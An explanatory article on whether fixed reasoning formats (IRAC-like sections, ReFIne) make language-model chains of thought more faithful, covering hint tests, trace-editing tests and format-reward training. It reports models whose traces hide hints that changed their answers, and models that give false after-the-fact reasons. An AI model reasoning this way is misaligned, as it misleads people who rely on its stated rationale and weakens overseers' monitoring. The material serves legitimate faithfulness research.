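# Training reasoning language models to follow fixed deliberation formats: does structure improve faithfulness?

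## What a fixed deliberation format is and what faithfulness means

A fixed deliberation format is a set of sections that a language model must fill, in a required order, when it writes out its reasoning. The sections might be the issue, the arguments on each side, the grounds for those arguments and the conclusion. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out reasoning before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents such a model as a function that takes a prompt and its context and returns intermediate reasoning and an answer. Researchers call the reasoning text a chain of thought, or a trace. Older chat models wrote one mainly when the user asked, for instance by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early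 examples, write one without being asked. To get the sections in a fixed order, developers show the model examples written in that order, reward it during training for producing the right headings, or do both.

A fixed order may make the trace a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer, or it may only make the trace tidier. The difference matters because people rely on reasons as well as answers. A judge may accept a risk score because the rationale beside it reads well, a doctor may act on a diagnosis because the checklist above it is complete, and an auditor may close a file because every section is filled in. If the stated rationale played no part in the model's decision, none of them has checked how the model reached it.

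Lawyers had a template of this kind long before language models. Law students learn to answer problems under the headings issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). The issue is the legal question the facts leave open, and the rule is the statute or precedent that governs it. The application applies the rule to the facts, and the conclusion answers the question. Mitchell Hamline's *IRAC* (2021), a handout from a US law school, presents plain IRAC as suitable for exams, where students must cover many issues that settled law largely resolves. For more advanced work, the school teaches a variant, CRAC or CREAC, which states the conclusion at both the start and the end.

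The order is there for the reader. The law teacher Mary Beth Beazley defends IRAC on that ground in *Fire, Flood, Famine & IRAC?*, her side of a 1990s newsletter debate over whether such formulas are desirable or dangerous. She argues that a reader has to learn what the issue is, which rule applies, how it applies and what follows. Touro Law's *Learning to Work With IRAC* compares the format to scaffolding or training wheels, and warns students that it doesn't make up for missing knowledge or analysis. These points are about good writing. They don't settle whether an IRAC answer records how its writer reached the conclusion, which is the question at issue with a language model.

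### One trace and four ways to spoil it

Take an invented case. A lease ends on 30 June and renews for a year unless the tenant gives notice. Clause 14 reads: "Notice must reach the landlord at least 30 days before the term ends. A posted letter reaches the landlord three days after posting." The tenant posts her letter on 29 May. The landlord's agent asks a model whether the notice was in time, and the model writes:

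> Issue: Did the tenant's notice reach the landlord in time to end the lease on 30 June?
>
> Arguments: For the tenant, she posted the letter 32 days before the end of the term. For the landlord, the lease counts notice from the day it arrives, and a letter posted on 29 May arrives on 1 June, 29 days before the end.
>
> Grounding: Clause 14, "Notice must reach the landlord at least 30 days before the term ends. A posted letter reaches the landlord three days after posting."
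>
> Conclusion: The notice was late, and the lease renews.

Suppose also that the model actually reached its answer by this calculation. The trace then has four separate properties. It complies with the format, because the required sections are all present and in order, whatever they contain. It is sound, because its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion. It is grounded, because the lease supports the claims the trace draws from it. It is faithful, because it accurately reports what led the model to the answer.

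Suppose the model now quotes clause 14 before it sets out the arguments. The trace contains the same sentences, and a lawyer trained on IRAC, which puts the rule before its application, might prefer this order. But this format requires the arguments first, so the trace fails on compliance alone, and a program that checks the headings will reject it.

Now suppose the sections are back in order, but the model makes a mistake with the dates. It adds three days to 29 May and gets 31 May instead of 1 June. Since 31 May is exactly 30 days before the end of the term, it concludes that the notice was in time. The headings are right and the quotation is accurate. The reasoning is unsound, but the trace is still faithful because the model did make this mistake and based its answer on it. Such a trace is useful to an auditor because it shows where the mistake happened.

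To spoil the grounding alone, change the lease. Clause 14 now contains only its first sentence, and the three-day rule comes from a statute on posted notices. The model applies the rule, which is good law, and reaches the right answer by it, but cites clause 14 as its source. Anyone who looks up the clause will find nothing there about the post. (One could call the wrong citation a false premise and mark the trace unsound as well. The reason to keep the two apart is that the argument goes through untouched once someone corrects the reference.)

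The last variation keeps the original lease and trace but adds a line to the agent's question: "Our solicitor says the notice was late". With that line included, the model would have answered "late" whatever the dates were. The trace's headings, argument and quotation are as sound as before, but it gives a false account of what produced the answer, and a reader can't detect this from the trace alone.

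### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A system can easily have one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce explanations that people like, but nothing in that training ties the text to the decision. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the judge has no reason to distrust it.

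Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Whether the model's answer is correct should play no part either, since a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation, as in the tenant's trace with the date slip. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

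Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that a method is transparent because its designers built it to be, and this applies to fixed deliberation formats too. Any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong. They therefore call for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For fixed formats, the sensible question is whether the required sections change the degree of faithfulness, and in which of these cases.

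### The hint test

Researchers cannot directly compare a model's internal process with its trace, but they can introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, did this with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models.

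In Young's procedure, the model answers a question first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young uses six kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model gave this answer before, an answer key left in the question's metadata, a remark about what the automated grader expects, an answer key that someone obtained without authorisation, and a reordering of the options that puts the wrong one first. If the model switches to the hinted option, Young counts the answer as influenced by the hint. For influenced answers only, a second language model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge it.

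Chen and colleagues, as Young reports them, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own rates range from 39.7% to 89.9%, with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. How acknowledgement is judged can change the rate substantially on its own. On the same 10,276 influenced answers, a procedure that looked for keywords first and consulted AI judges only on the rest gave 82.6%, while a single AI judge gave 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 98.9% and 68.3%. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), points to a difference in what is being measured, since a trace may mention a hint and then override it rather than base its conclusion on it. The study advises against comparing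 rates from papers that used different classifiers, and the size of these gaps supports that advice.

When a hint changes a model's answer and the trace omits the hint, the test shows that the trace left out something that affected the answer, but not that the rest of the trace is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many such omissions make a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a model's computation runs through many parallel operations and any readable narrative must leave most of them out. At least 80% of the influenced traces from their three small models failed the hint test. They then sampled more traces for the same questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of sixteen traces from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in close to 90% of cases, while the other two models stayed below half. When the hint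 was in metadata or visual marks, sampling more traces barely helped.

This doesn't help a doctor much, because a doctor sees one trace and not sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava's other finding matters more. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that goes around it, and found that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the same possibility, that a slight bias builds up through the reasoning with little or no mention. In the tenant's case, the solicitor's line might lead the model to dwell on the landlord's arguments. The answer would then follow from the written arguments, even though the line had biased them.

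The test can also overstate a model's faithfulness. A model would score 100% if every trace cited the hint as the reason for its answer, because the test counts only answers that the hint changed. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) also counts traces that cite the hint when it had no influence. Its score is the square root of the product of the rate at which a monitor reading the trace detects real influence and the rate at which the monitor correctly finds none. If every trace cites the hint and the monitor therefore always reports influence, the score is zero.

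Young's rule would also drop some cases where a hint influenced the model without changing its answer. The solicitor's line pushed the model towards "late", but the lease also implies that answer, and the model would have reached it without the line by working through the dates. Using only hints that point to a wrong option avoids this problem, but it leaves out hints that happen to be right.

### The alteration test

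The other basic test changes the trace and keeps the question the same. If the model derives its answer from the trace, changing the trace should change the answer. In the tenant's case, a researcher would replace "1 June" with "31 May", correct the day count to match, and let the model write a new conclusion. A model that works from its trace will now conclude that the notice was in time, but the model that was following the solicitor will still write "late". This test therefore catches the case that the hint test missed.

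Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested faithfulness in four ways. They cut the trace short and asked for the answer at once. They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. They had a language model reword the trace to see whether the phrasing carried hidden information. They also replaced the whole trace with dots to see whether the extra computing time alone helped. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. When they changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model's answer plainly depended on the trace, because it computed 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

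The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its trace when it cannot do the task without one. If so, the same model may pass the test on hard questions and fail it on easy ones.

If altering a reasoning step changes the answer, the answer depends causally on that step, but faithfulness requires more. Lanham and colleagues state that reasoning which shapes the answer may still misreport how the model reached it, and that they cannot confirm any trace is faithful without a separate view of the internal process. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the information in the altered step may have reached the answer through the model's internal computation.

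Editing a reasoning trace can overstate how much a model depends on its stated steps. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models chains of lookups among made-up names, so that changing any one step implied a known new answer. They first ran the usual test, writing a different name into the trace. Then they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations, the numbers it computes at the words of that step, with activations from a run in which the step had come out differently. For Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases and the activation swap in 76.9%. Part of the apparent dependence may therefore come from the model rereading the edited text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane would treat scores from text edits as upper bounds, which seems prudent, although their tasks are artificial and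 their models small.

Different edits also give conflicting results. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares traces across languages. In its experiments, rewording a trace changed the answer in 16% of cases, while planting a mistake in it changed the answer in only 8%. The rewordings altered far more of the text than the instructions allowed. By Lanham and colleagues' interpretation, some languages would appear more faithful on one test and less faithful on the other.

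### Why the two tests can disagree

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a precise account of what each test leaves out. Write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer. A faithful trace should meet three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so that little uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who has read it. In symbols, H(A | C) is low.
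- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The hint test checks for failures of completeness, and the alteration test for failures of necessity. These conditions are independent, so a trace can drive the answer and still omit something in the prompt that affected it. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged a hint in 89.4% of the answers the hint had changed, compared with 54.3% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. But one of their measures of necessity, how far the answer shifts when the model cannot see its trace, ranked the two models in the opposite order. They conclude that this measure is biased and prefer another that agrees with the hint test.

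Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, show that a model's answer can depend on a reason the model doesn't disclose when asked. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted a sentence in the trace rejecting an obvious candidate, such as Einstein, out of hatred for humans. The obvious candidate appeared in over 99% of lists without the sentence, but in only 7.8% to 26.4% with it, depending on the model. When asked why the name was missing, the models gave the planted reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of replies and otherwise offered respectable but unrelated explanations. They disclosed a milder planted reason more often, up to 70.9% of the time for one model. The experiment counts against explanations that a model gives afterwards more than against the trace itself, because the planted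 sentence was still readable in the trace.

### Other things papers call faithful

"Faithfulness" has other meanings, so a paper on structured reasoning may report a gain in it that concerns none of the above. Wang and colleagues point out that research on hallucination uses the word for agreement with the user's input, which is grounding. They also list work that calls a case faithful when the answer and the steps are both correct. By that standard, the tenant's trace with the date slip is not faithful, although it records the slip exactly.

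For fixed formats, the most important sense of "faithfulness" is agreement between sections. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ask models to fill in a checklist or rubric and then decide. They call the share of decisions that match what the checklist implies "in-distribution faithfulness". They add that a match does not prove the model relied on the checklist, because it may have reached the same decision by a shortcut from the question. For example, a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist expects the model's diagnosis to reflect the correction, but can only find out whether it does by making the correction.

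The safest way to read a claim about faithfulness is to check what the researchers measured. Comparing the trace with a document measures grounding. Comparing the conclusion with the sections above it measures consistency, which is one part of soundness. Asking people or an AI judge how good the reasoning looks measures plausibility, but asking a judge only whether the trace mentions a cause already established by experiment does not. Evidence about faithfulness requires changing the prompt, the trace or the model's internals and recording the effect on the answer or the trace. Even then, the result is specific to the test used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, trained models to do better on one measure and then checked the others. It found that measures based on altering the trace and measures based on making the model unlearn a step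 are related but asymmetric, and it recommends evaluating them as a group.

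## How a model is trained to follow a format

A developer who wants the tenant's trace to have its four sections can ask for them in the prompt. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model may still skip a section or rename a heading. Constrained decoding prevents this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, a program rules out the tokens that would break the required layout before the model picks one. The heading "Grounding" then appears even if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand, but the model still generates the text in each section.

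Training changes the weights so that the model tends to produce the format by itself. Training on examples and training by reward check different parts of the trace against different standards, and these differences determine whether either method could make a trace more faithful.

### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs examples that pair a question with a trace in the required format and an answer. People can write these, but for large collections developers often have a language model convert existing traces. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *InftyThink+* for a format that splits long reasoning into rounds. The model ends each round with a summary and starts the next with only the question and that summary. The researchers cut ordinary traces at paragraph breaks into segments of up to 6,000 tokens and had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, summarise each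 segment.

An earlier version of the method gave the summarising model all the reasoning up to that point. Yan and colleagues gave it only the previous summary and the current segment, because the trained model will receive nothing else. If the summaries drew on earlier reasoning, the training examples would contain details missing from the model's input, and it would learn to invent such details. A grounding section carries the same risk. If the examples quote clause 14 of a lease but the training questions leave out the lease, the model learns to write quotations without a source.

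During SFT, the model reads the question x and the example up to some point, and predicts the next token. For an example with tokens t₁ to t_N, the loss is

L = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_N | x, t₁, …, t_N−1)]

If the next word in the example is "late" and the model gives it a probability of 50%, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At 99% it adds 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The heading "Grounding" comes at the same point in every example, so the model soon predicts it almost perfectly. Dates and clause numbers vary from case to case and are harder to learn.

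This formula doesn't depend on whether the dates are right or whether the conclusion follows from them. Yan and colleagues say the same of their summaries, noting that the SFT objective doesn't account for whether the final answer is correct. A developer can select for correctness, for instance by discarding examples with wrong answers, but the model still only learns to reproduce the text that remains.

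Some evidence also suggests that SFT taught the model mostly the format. After SFT, replacing the model's own summaries with summaries from Qwen3-4B-Instruct raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%, apparently because the model had learned to write summaries that suited its own later reasoning. Each difference is less than one problem out of 30, although the pattern was the same on two other contests.

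In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) imposed a format on a million free-form solutions to mathematics problems. They cut each solution wherever a cue such as "Wait" or "Hmm" appeared and labelled each piece a "try" block. A larger model, Llama-70B-Instruct, then wrote a short "outcome" stating each piece's main conclusion. Solutions averaged about seven pairs, with an average of 689 tokens in a try block and 103 in an outcome.

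Sarwar and colleagues compared SFT on these examples with SFT on the original solutions. The new format raised the average score of Llama-Nemotron-8B on seven mathematics tests from 71.0 to 73.6. A Qwen2.5 model improved from 63.6 to 68.7, but more than half of that gain came from AIME 2024. In a control experiment with the Llama model, they replaced every token in the outcomes with a blank symbol, which removed the content but kept the length. The average was 72.2, so nearly half of the gain remained.

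These examples also have a weakness as demonstrations of faithful reasoning. Llama-70B-Instruct wrote each outcome after the next try block already existed, so the outcomes played no part in the reasoning that followed them. A model could imitate such examples perfectly by writing good outcomes and then ignoring them. In a second round of SFT, Sarwar and colleagues hid each try block once its outcome was complete, so that later steps had to rely on the outcome, and they deleted the block at the same point during testing. The average score fell from 73.6 to 67.2, which suggests that the outcomes left out information the later steps needed.

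Even after the try block was removed, information from it could reach later reasoning without appearing in the outcome's text. This is because the model kept the internal values it had computed for the outcome while the try block was still in context. In InftyThink+, by contrast, only the text of the summary goes into the next round. Both designs make later reasoning depend on a required section, which SFT on a format does not do by itself.

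### Training the markers alone

SFT usually teaches headings and content together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, separate them. Their training data contain questions and reference answers but no traces, so the model has no reasoning to imitate. It writes its own, between a marker that opens the reasoning and a marker that closes it. For a trace z, the format loss is

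L_format = −log p(opening marker | x) − log p(closing marker | x, opening marker, z)

This is the SFT loss computed only on the two markers. It has a weight of 0.3 in training, and Wang, Liu and colleagues prefer it to a rigid constraint because it doesn't heavily penalise exploration. If the model reaches the length limit without closing its reasoning, the training program adds the closing marker so the attempt is still usable.

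A separate reward shapes the text between the markers. It measures how probable the reference answer is under the model given the model's own trace, and subtracts the same measure for an empty trace. A trace gets no reward unless it makes the reference answer more probable, which comes close to rewarding causal dependence. But the reward doesn't require disclosure. In the tenant's case, a trace that argued well for "late" and never mentioned the solicitor could raise the probability of "late" as much as a trace that did mention the solicitor.

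The choice of reward strongly affected the traces. One method that Wang, Liu and colleagues reimplemented for comparison rewards the average probability of the answer's tokens. Tokens that are easy to predict anyway can give a trace a high score, and under this reward the traces became short and repetitive. Under the new rewards, which give more weight to difficult tokens, the traces stayed long and an AI judge rated them higher. The judge's ratings measure plausibility, but the collapse into short, repetitive text shows that the markers alone do little for the reasoning between them.

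### Rewarding the format

The common recipe for rewarding a format goes back to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no SFT. A prompt told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and reinforcement learning then scored each attempt by a simple rule:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

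DeepSeek's reward gives equal weight to accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests. For format, it checks that the reasoning is inside its markers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses. It also set no requirements for the structure of the reasoning beyond these markers, to see how the reasoning would develop without further guidance.

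R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began training R1 with SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning. Many later projects also use SFT to establish the format and then reinforcement learning to improve the results.

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on logic puzzles using two format rewards adapted from Open-R1, a public code library, and prints the code for both. The first function looks for four markers, which open and close the reasoning and the answer. It adds 0.25 for each marker that occurs exactly once, so an output that nearly follows the format gets partial credit. It doesn't check the order, so an output with the answer before the reasoning can still score 1.

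The second function searches for a reasoning block followed by an answer block and returns the share of the text that the two blocks cover. The score therefore falls if the blocks are in the wrong order or if there is text outside them. But the search pattern accepts blocks of any length, including zero, so an output containing only the four markers would get full marks from both functions.

The same kind of check works for longer formats. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, with a format reward of 1 if all required fields appeared in the correct order and 0 otherwise. A version for the tenant's trace would look for the headings issue, arguments, grounding and conclusion. It would give the same score whether a section contained a correct quotation of clause 14, an invented one or nothing.

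### Four traces and a group average

DeepSeek trained its models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each output against others that the model wrote for the same question. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. If output i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of an output's tokens if the output's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, within limits on how much one update can change the model. Every token in the output gets the same advantage, so a good score for the conclusion also reinforces the arguments before it, whether or not the model used them to reach it.

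Suppose a model writes four traces about the tenant's notice. One is right and formatted, one right but unformatted, one wrong but formatted, and one wrong and unformatted. Under DeepSeek's rule, they score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives ±1.22 and leaves the zeros unchanged.) The wrong but formatted trace therefore gets the same advantage as the right but unformatted one.

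This follows from adding the rewards before comparing the outputs. *BalCapRL* (2026), which concerns image captions, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two outputs with the same total reward, even if their individual rewards differ. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct output can even receive a negative advantage. If all four answers about the notice are right but one trace lacks its headings, the scores are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the trace without headings gets an advantage of −1.73.

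Developers can change the balance by changing the rule. The table applies the ordinary GRPO formula to the same four traces.

| Trace | Equal weights | Format worth 0.1 | Format counts only if the answer is right | Any format failure scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, formatted | +1.41 | +1.09 | +1.51 | +1.51 |
| Right, unformatted | 0 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, formatted | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
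| Wrong, unformatted | −1.41 | −1.09 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Zhao and colleagues used the weights in the second column, with 0.05 for each of their two format functions and 1 for a correct answer. At the other extreme, the format reward in *SeGDeP* (2026), a method for outlining objects in images, was typically four to five times as large as either reward for getting the outline right, because it added points for each well-formed question and answer in the trace. The last column resembles the rule in *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which trains models to operate computers and ends an attempt with a score of −1 after an invalid tool call. That makes sense for an agent that can't act without valid calls, but in written reasoning the same rule would score a wrong answer in the correct format above a right answer with a formatting error.

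A small format weight gives less protection than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often pursues the easy one whatever the weights. One reason may be that the formula divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If all four answers are wrong and three follow the format, those three get +0.58 each and the fourth gets −1.73, whether the format is worth 1 or 0.1. On questions too hard for it, the model therefore learns only to format its wrong answers. Rewarding the format only when the answer is right, as in the third column, avoids this. Liu and colleagues report that making the easier reward depend on the harder one in this way worked better than weights alone.

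The main proposal is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results. In five training runs on tool calling with a small Qwen model, this consistently scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. It doesn't break the tie in the example, though. The four traces get +1, +1, −1 and −1 for accuracy and +1, −1, +1 and −1 for format, so the tidy wrong answer and the untidy right one both total 0. To separate them, the developer still has to decide that accuracy matters more.

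Models usually learn a simple format quickly, and then the format reward stops affecting the advantages. When every trace in a group complies, the format reward adds 1 to each trace's accuracy reward and to the group's mean. Subtracting the mean cancels the added 1, and the standard deviation is unchanged. If two of four formatted answers are right, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as they would be without a format reward.

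*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) warns that the format reward may reach its maximum early, dominate the total reward and dilute the accuracy reward. When every trace in a group earns the same format reward, that reward can still dominate the total, but it cancels out of the advantages and so can't dilute the accuracy reward there. The dilution happens earlier, while only some traces comply. After that, the format reward affects training only when a trace breaks the format, for example by dropping a heading, which lowers that trace's advantage.

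From that point, only the other rewards shape what the sections contain. Under DeepSeek's rule, the only other reward is for the accuracy of the final answer, so training becomes outcome-only in a fixed layout. Suppose one trace reaches "late" by counting the days, and another reaches it by following the solicitor and then fills in the same four sections. Both score 2, so training reinforces them equally. The format reward can't assess the content, but developers can add rewards that do, such as one for citations that a program has checked against the source.

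### When the task enforces the format

Yan and colleagues decided against a separate format reward for InftyThink+. Their system has to find the summary in each output before it can start the next round. If the summary's markers are broken, the program can't read it, so the reasoning stops and the attempt usually receives no reward. Because the task reward already penalises bad formatting in this way, they consider a second reward largely redundant. They add that it might push the model towards matching the template instead of reasoning better. They base these arguments on the system's design, not on a training run with the extra reward.

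The argument also relies on the earlier SFT. Yan and colleagues call this stage practically indispensable for their format because, without it, the model typically fails to produce well-formed summaries, which leaves reinforcement learning with few successful attempts to learn from.

Most deliberation formats don't have this property. If the tenant's trace has no grounding section, a program can still read "late" under the conclusion and mark it correct. The argument would apply if a later step depended on the section, for example if a second model had to decide the case using only the quoted clause and the listed arguments. The first model would then lose its reward if it left the grounding section empty or left the three-day rule out of the quotation.

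## The view that structure makes reasoning more faithful

The argument that a fixed format makes a trace more faithful depends on the order of the format's sections. If a model lists its facts before it reasons, readers can more easily notice a later premise that isn't on the list. A plan gives the derivation steps to follow. A language model writes each word with all the earlier words as input, so it also draws on the facts and the plan when it writes the derivation. Supporters of the view therefore expect the early sections to commit the model to those facts and that plan, as well as inform the reader.

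In the tenant's case, a facts section would contain clause 14, the date of posting and the end of the term. If the model listed everything in the agent's question, the section would also include the solicitor's opinion. The agent would then know to ask whether that opinion had determined the answer.

An earlier version of the idea, *HoT* (2025), used only prompting. Its prompt includes eight worked examples and has the model repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then write an answer whose statements link back to those tags. The hypothesis is that choosing which facts to tag makes the model attend to them, which should reduce invented claims and raise accuracy.

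Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, agree that a model should restate source facts while it reasons, because citations added afterwards play no part in the reasoning. But they say restating facts at fixed positions produces redundant traces, so they train models to restate a fact only when a step needs it. On five sets of questions about long documents, their version of Qwen3-4B averaged an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) of 55.3, with traces of 401 tokens. CARE, an earlier method that also restates source facts, averaged 52.3 with 1,641 tokens. "Faithful" in their title means grounded in the supplied documents.

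Early evidence for the view came from question decomposition, in which a model breaks a question into subquestions and answers those before the original. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of prompting an Anthropic model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, planting a mistake in the trace changed 9.6% of answers. It changed 28.7% when the model wrote its reasoning as pairs of subquestions and answers, and 33.6% when the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question. Accuracy was 86.0%, 85.6% and 81.8% respectively. By this measure, the question-and-answer format tripled the model's dependence on its trace while lowering accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

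In the same study, Radhakrishnan and colleagues also added a remark to each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning and by 29.1 points when the model answered subquestions in a single context, but by only 9.2 points when it answered them in separate contexts. They never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning. Separate contexts probably helped because they kept the suggestion out of most of the reasoning. The single-context version is closer to a fixed deliberation format, and it made the model more dependent on its written steps than ordinary reasoning did, but also more easily swayed by a hint that its reasoning didn't mention.

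### ReFIne and its six sections

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, turned the argument into a training method for reasoning models. They published it in October 2025 and later added many further tests. A ReFIne trace has six sections, in this order:

- Understanding: the model restates the problem and what it asks for. This fixes the interpretation early, so that the model is less likely to change the question as it goes.
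- Facts: the model lists all the quantities, conditions and constraints it will rely on.
- Plan: the model sets out numbered steps, without doing the calculations.
- Think: the model works through the derivation and refers by name to the earlier sections. If it changes its approach, it has to explain what was wrong with the previous one.
- Final answer: the model gives the result and a brief justification.
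- Self-assessment: the model reviews its reasoning and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10.

The *ReFIne* project page shows a complete trace for a primary-school problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model lists these numbers under facts and writes a four-step plan. In the derivation, it follows the plan using the listed numbers and gets $18, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. The plan already adds three and four to get seven, so the model did some of the solving before the derivation. The problem is so easy that the trace alone can't show whether the model needed the plan.

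### How ReFIne trains the model

To make SFT examples, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 problems from a public mathematics collection. Qwen3-8B wrote the sections one at a time, with separate instructions for each and access to the earlier sections. The instructions for the derivation required explicit references to those earlier sections. The researchers then discarded the traces with wrong answers, which left about 8,000.

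These examples avoid a weakness in those of Sarwar and colleagues, where a second model wrote each "outcome" after the reasoning that appears below it had already been written. Here the facts and the plan were written first, so the derivation could use them. Discarding the wrong answers left mostly high confidence scores, so the researchers spread the scores a little more evenly while keeping their ranking.

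GRPO followed on 2,000 problems. Qwen3-8B had failed 1,400 of them while writing the examples, and the other 600 were new. For each problem the model wrote four traces, and each trace earned four rewards:

r_corr = 1 if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise

r_struct = 1 if every section marker appears exactly once and in order, and 0 otherwise

r_ref = ⅓ for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the derivation

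r_conf = 1 − (p − r_corr)² − m

Here p is the confidence score divided by 10, and m is 1 if the score is missing and 0 otherwise. The total gives each reward the same weight:

R = 0.25 × (r_corr + r_struct + r_ref + r_conf)

A right answer with every section in place, all three words and a confidence of 8 out of 10 scores 0.99. A wrong answer with the same sections and words but a confidence of 2 scores 0.74. None of the four terms measures whether the listed facts are true or complete, or whether the trace discloses a hint.

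For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained a "Plain" version of each model. It started from the same Qwen3 model and used the same amount of data, but its SFT examples contained only a derivation and a final answer. Its GRPO stage was outcome-only, meaning it rewarded only correct answers. They trained both versions at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Disclosure

After training, an average of more than 99.7% of ReFIne's traces followed the format. To measure disclosure, Sun and colleagues ran each problem twice, the second time with a hint that an authoritative professor "indicates the answer is" a certain value. This value was always correct, whereas Young's hints pointed to wrong options. Among the problems that the model got wrong without the hint and right with it, they measured the share of hinted traces that mentioned the hint.

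| Model | AIME-2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFIne 1.7B | 0.733 | 0.863 | 0.829 | 0.749 |
| Plain 1.7B | 0.476 | 0.786 | 0.714 | 0.642 |
| ReFIne 4B | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.983 |
| Plain 4B | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.634 | 0.717 |
| ReFIne 8B | 0.957 | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.966 |
| Plain 8B | 0.660 | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.894 |

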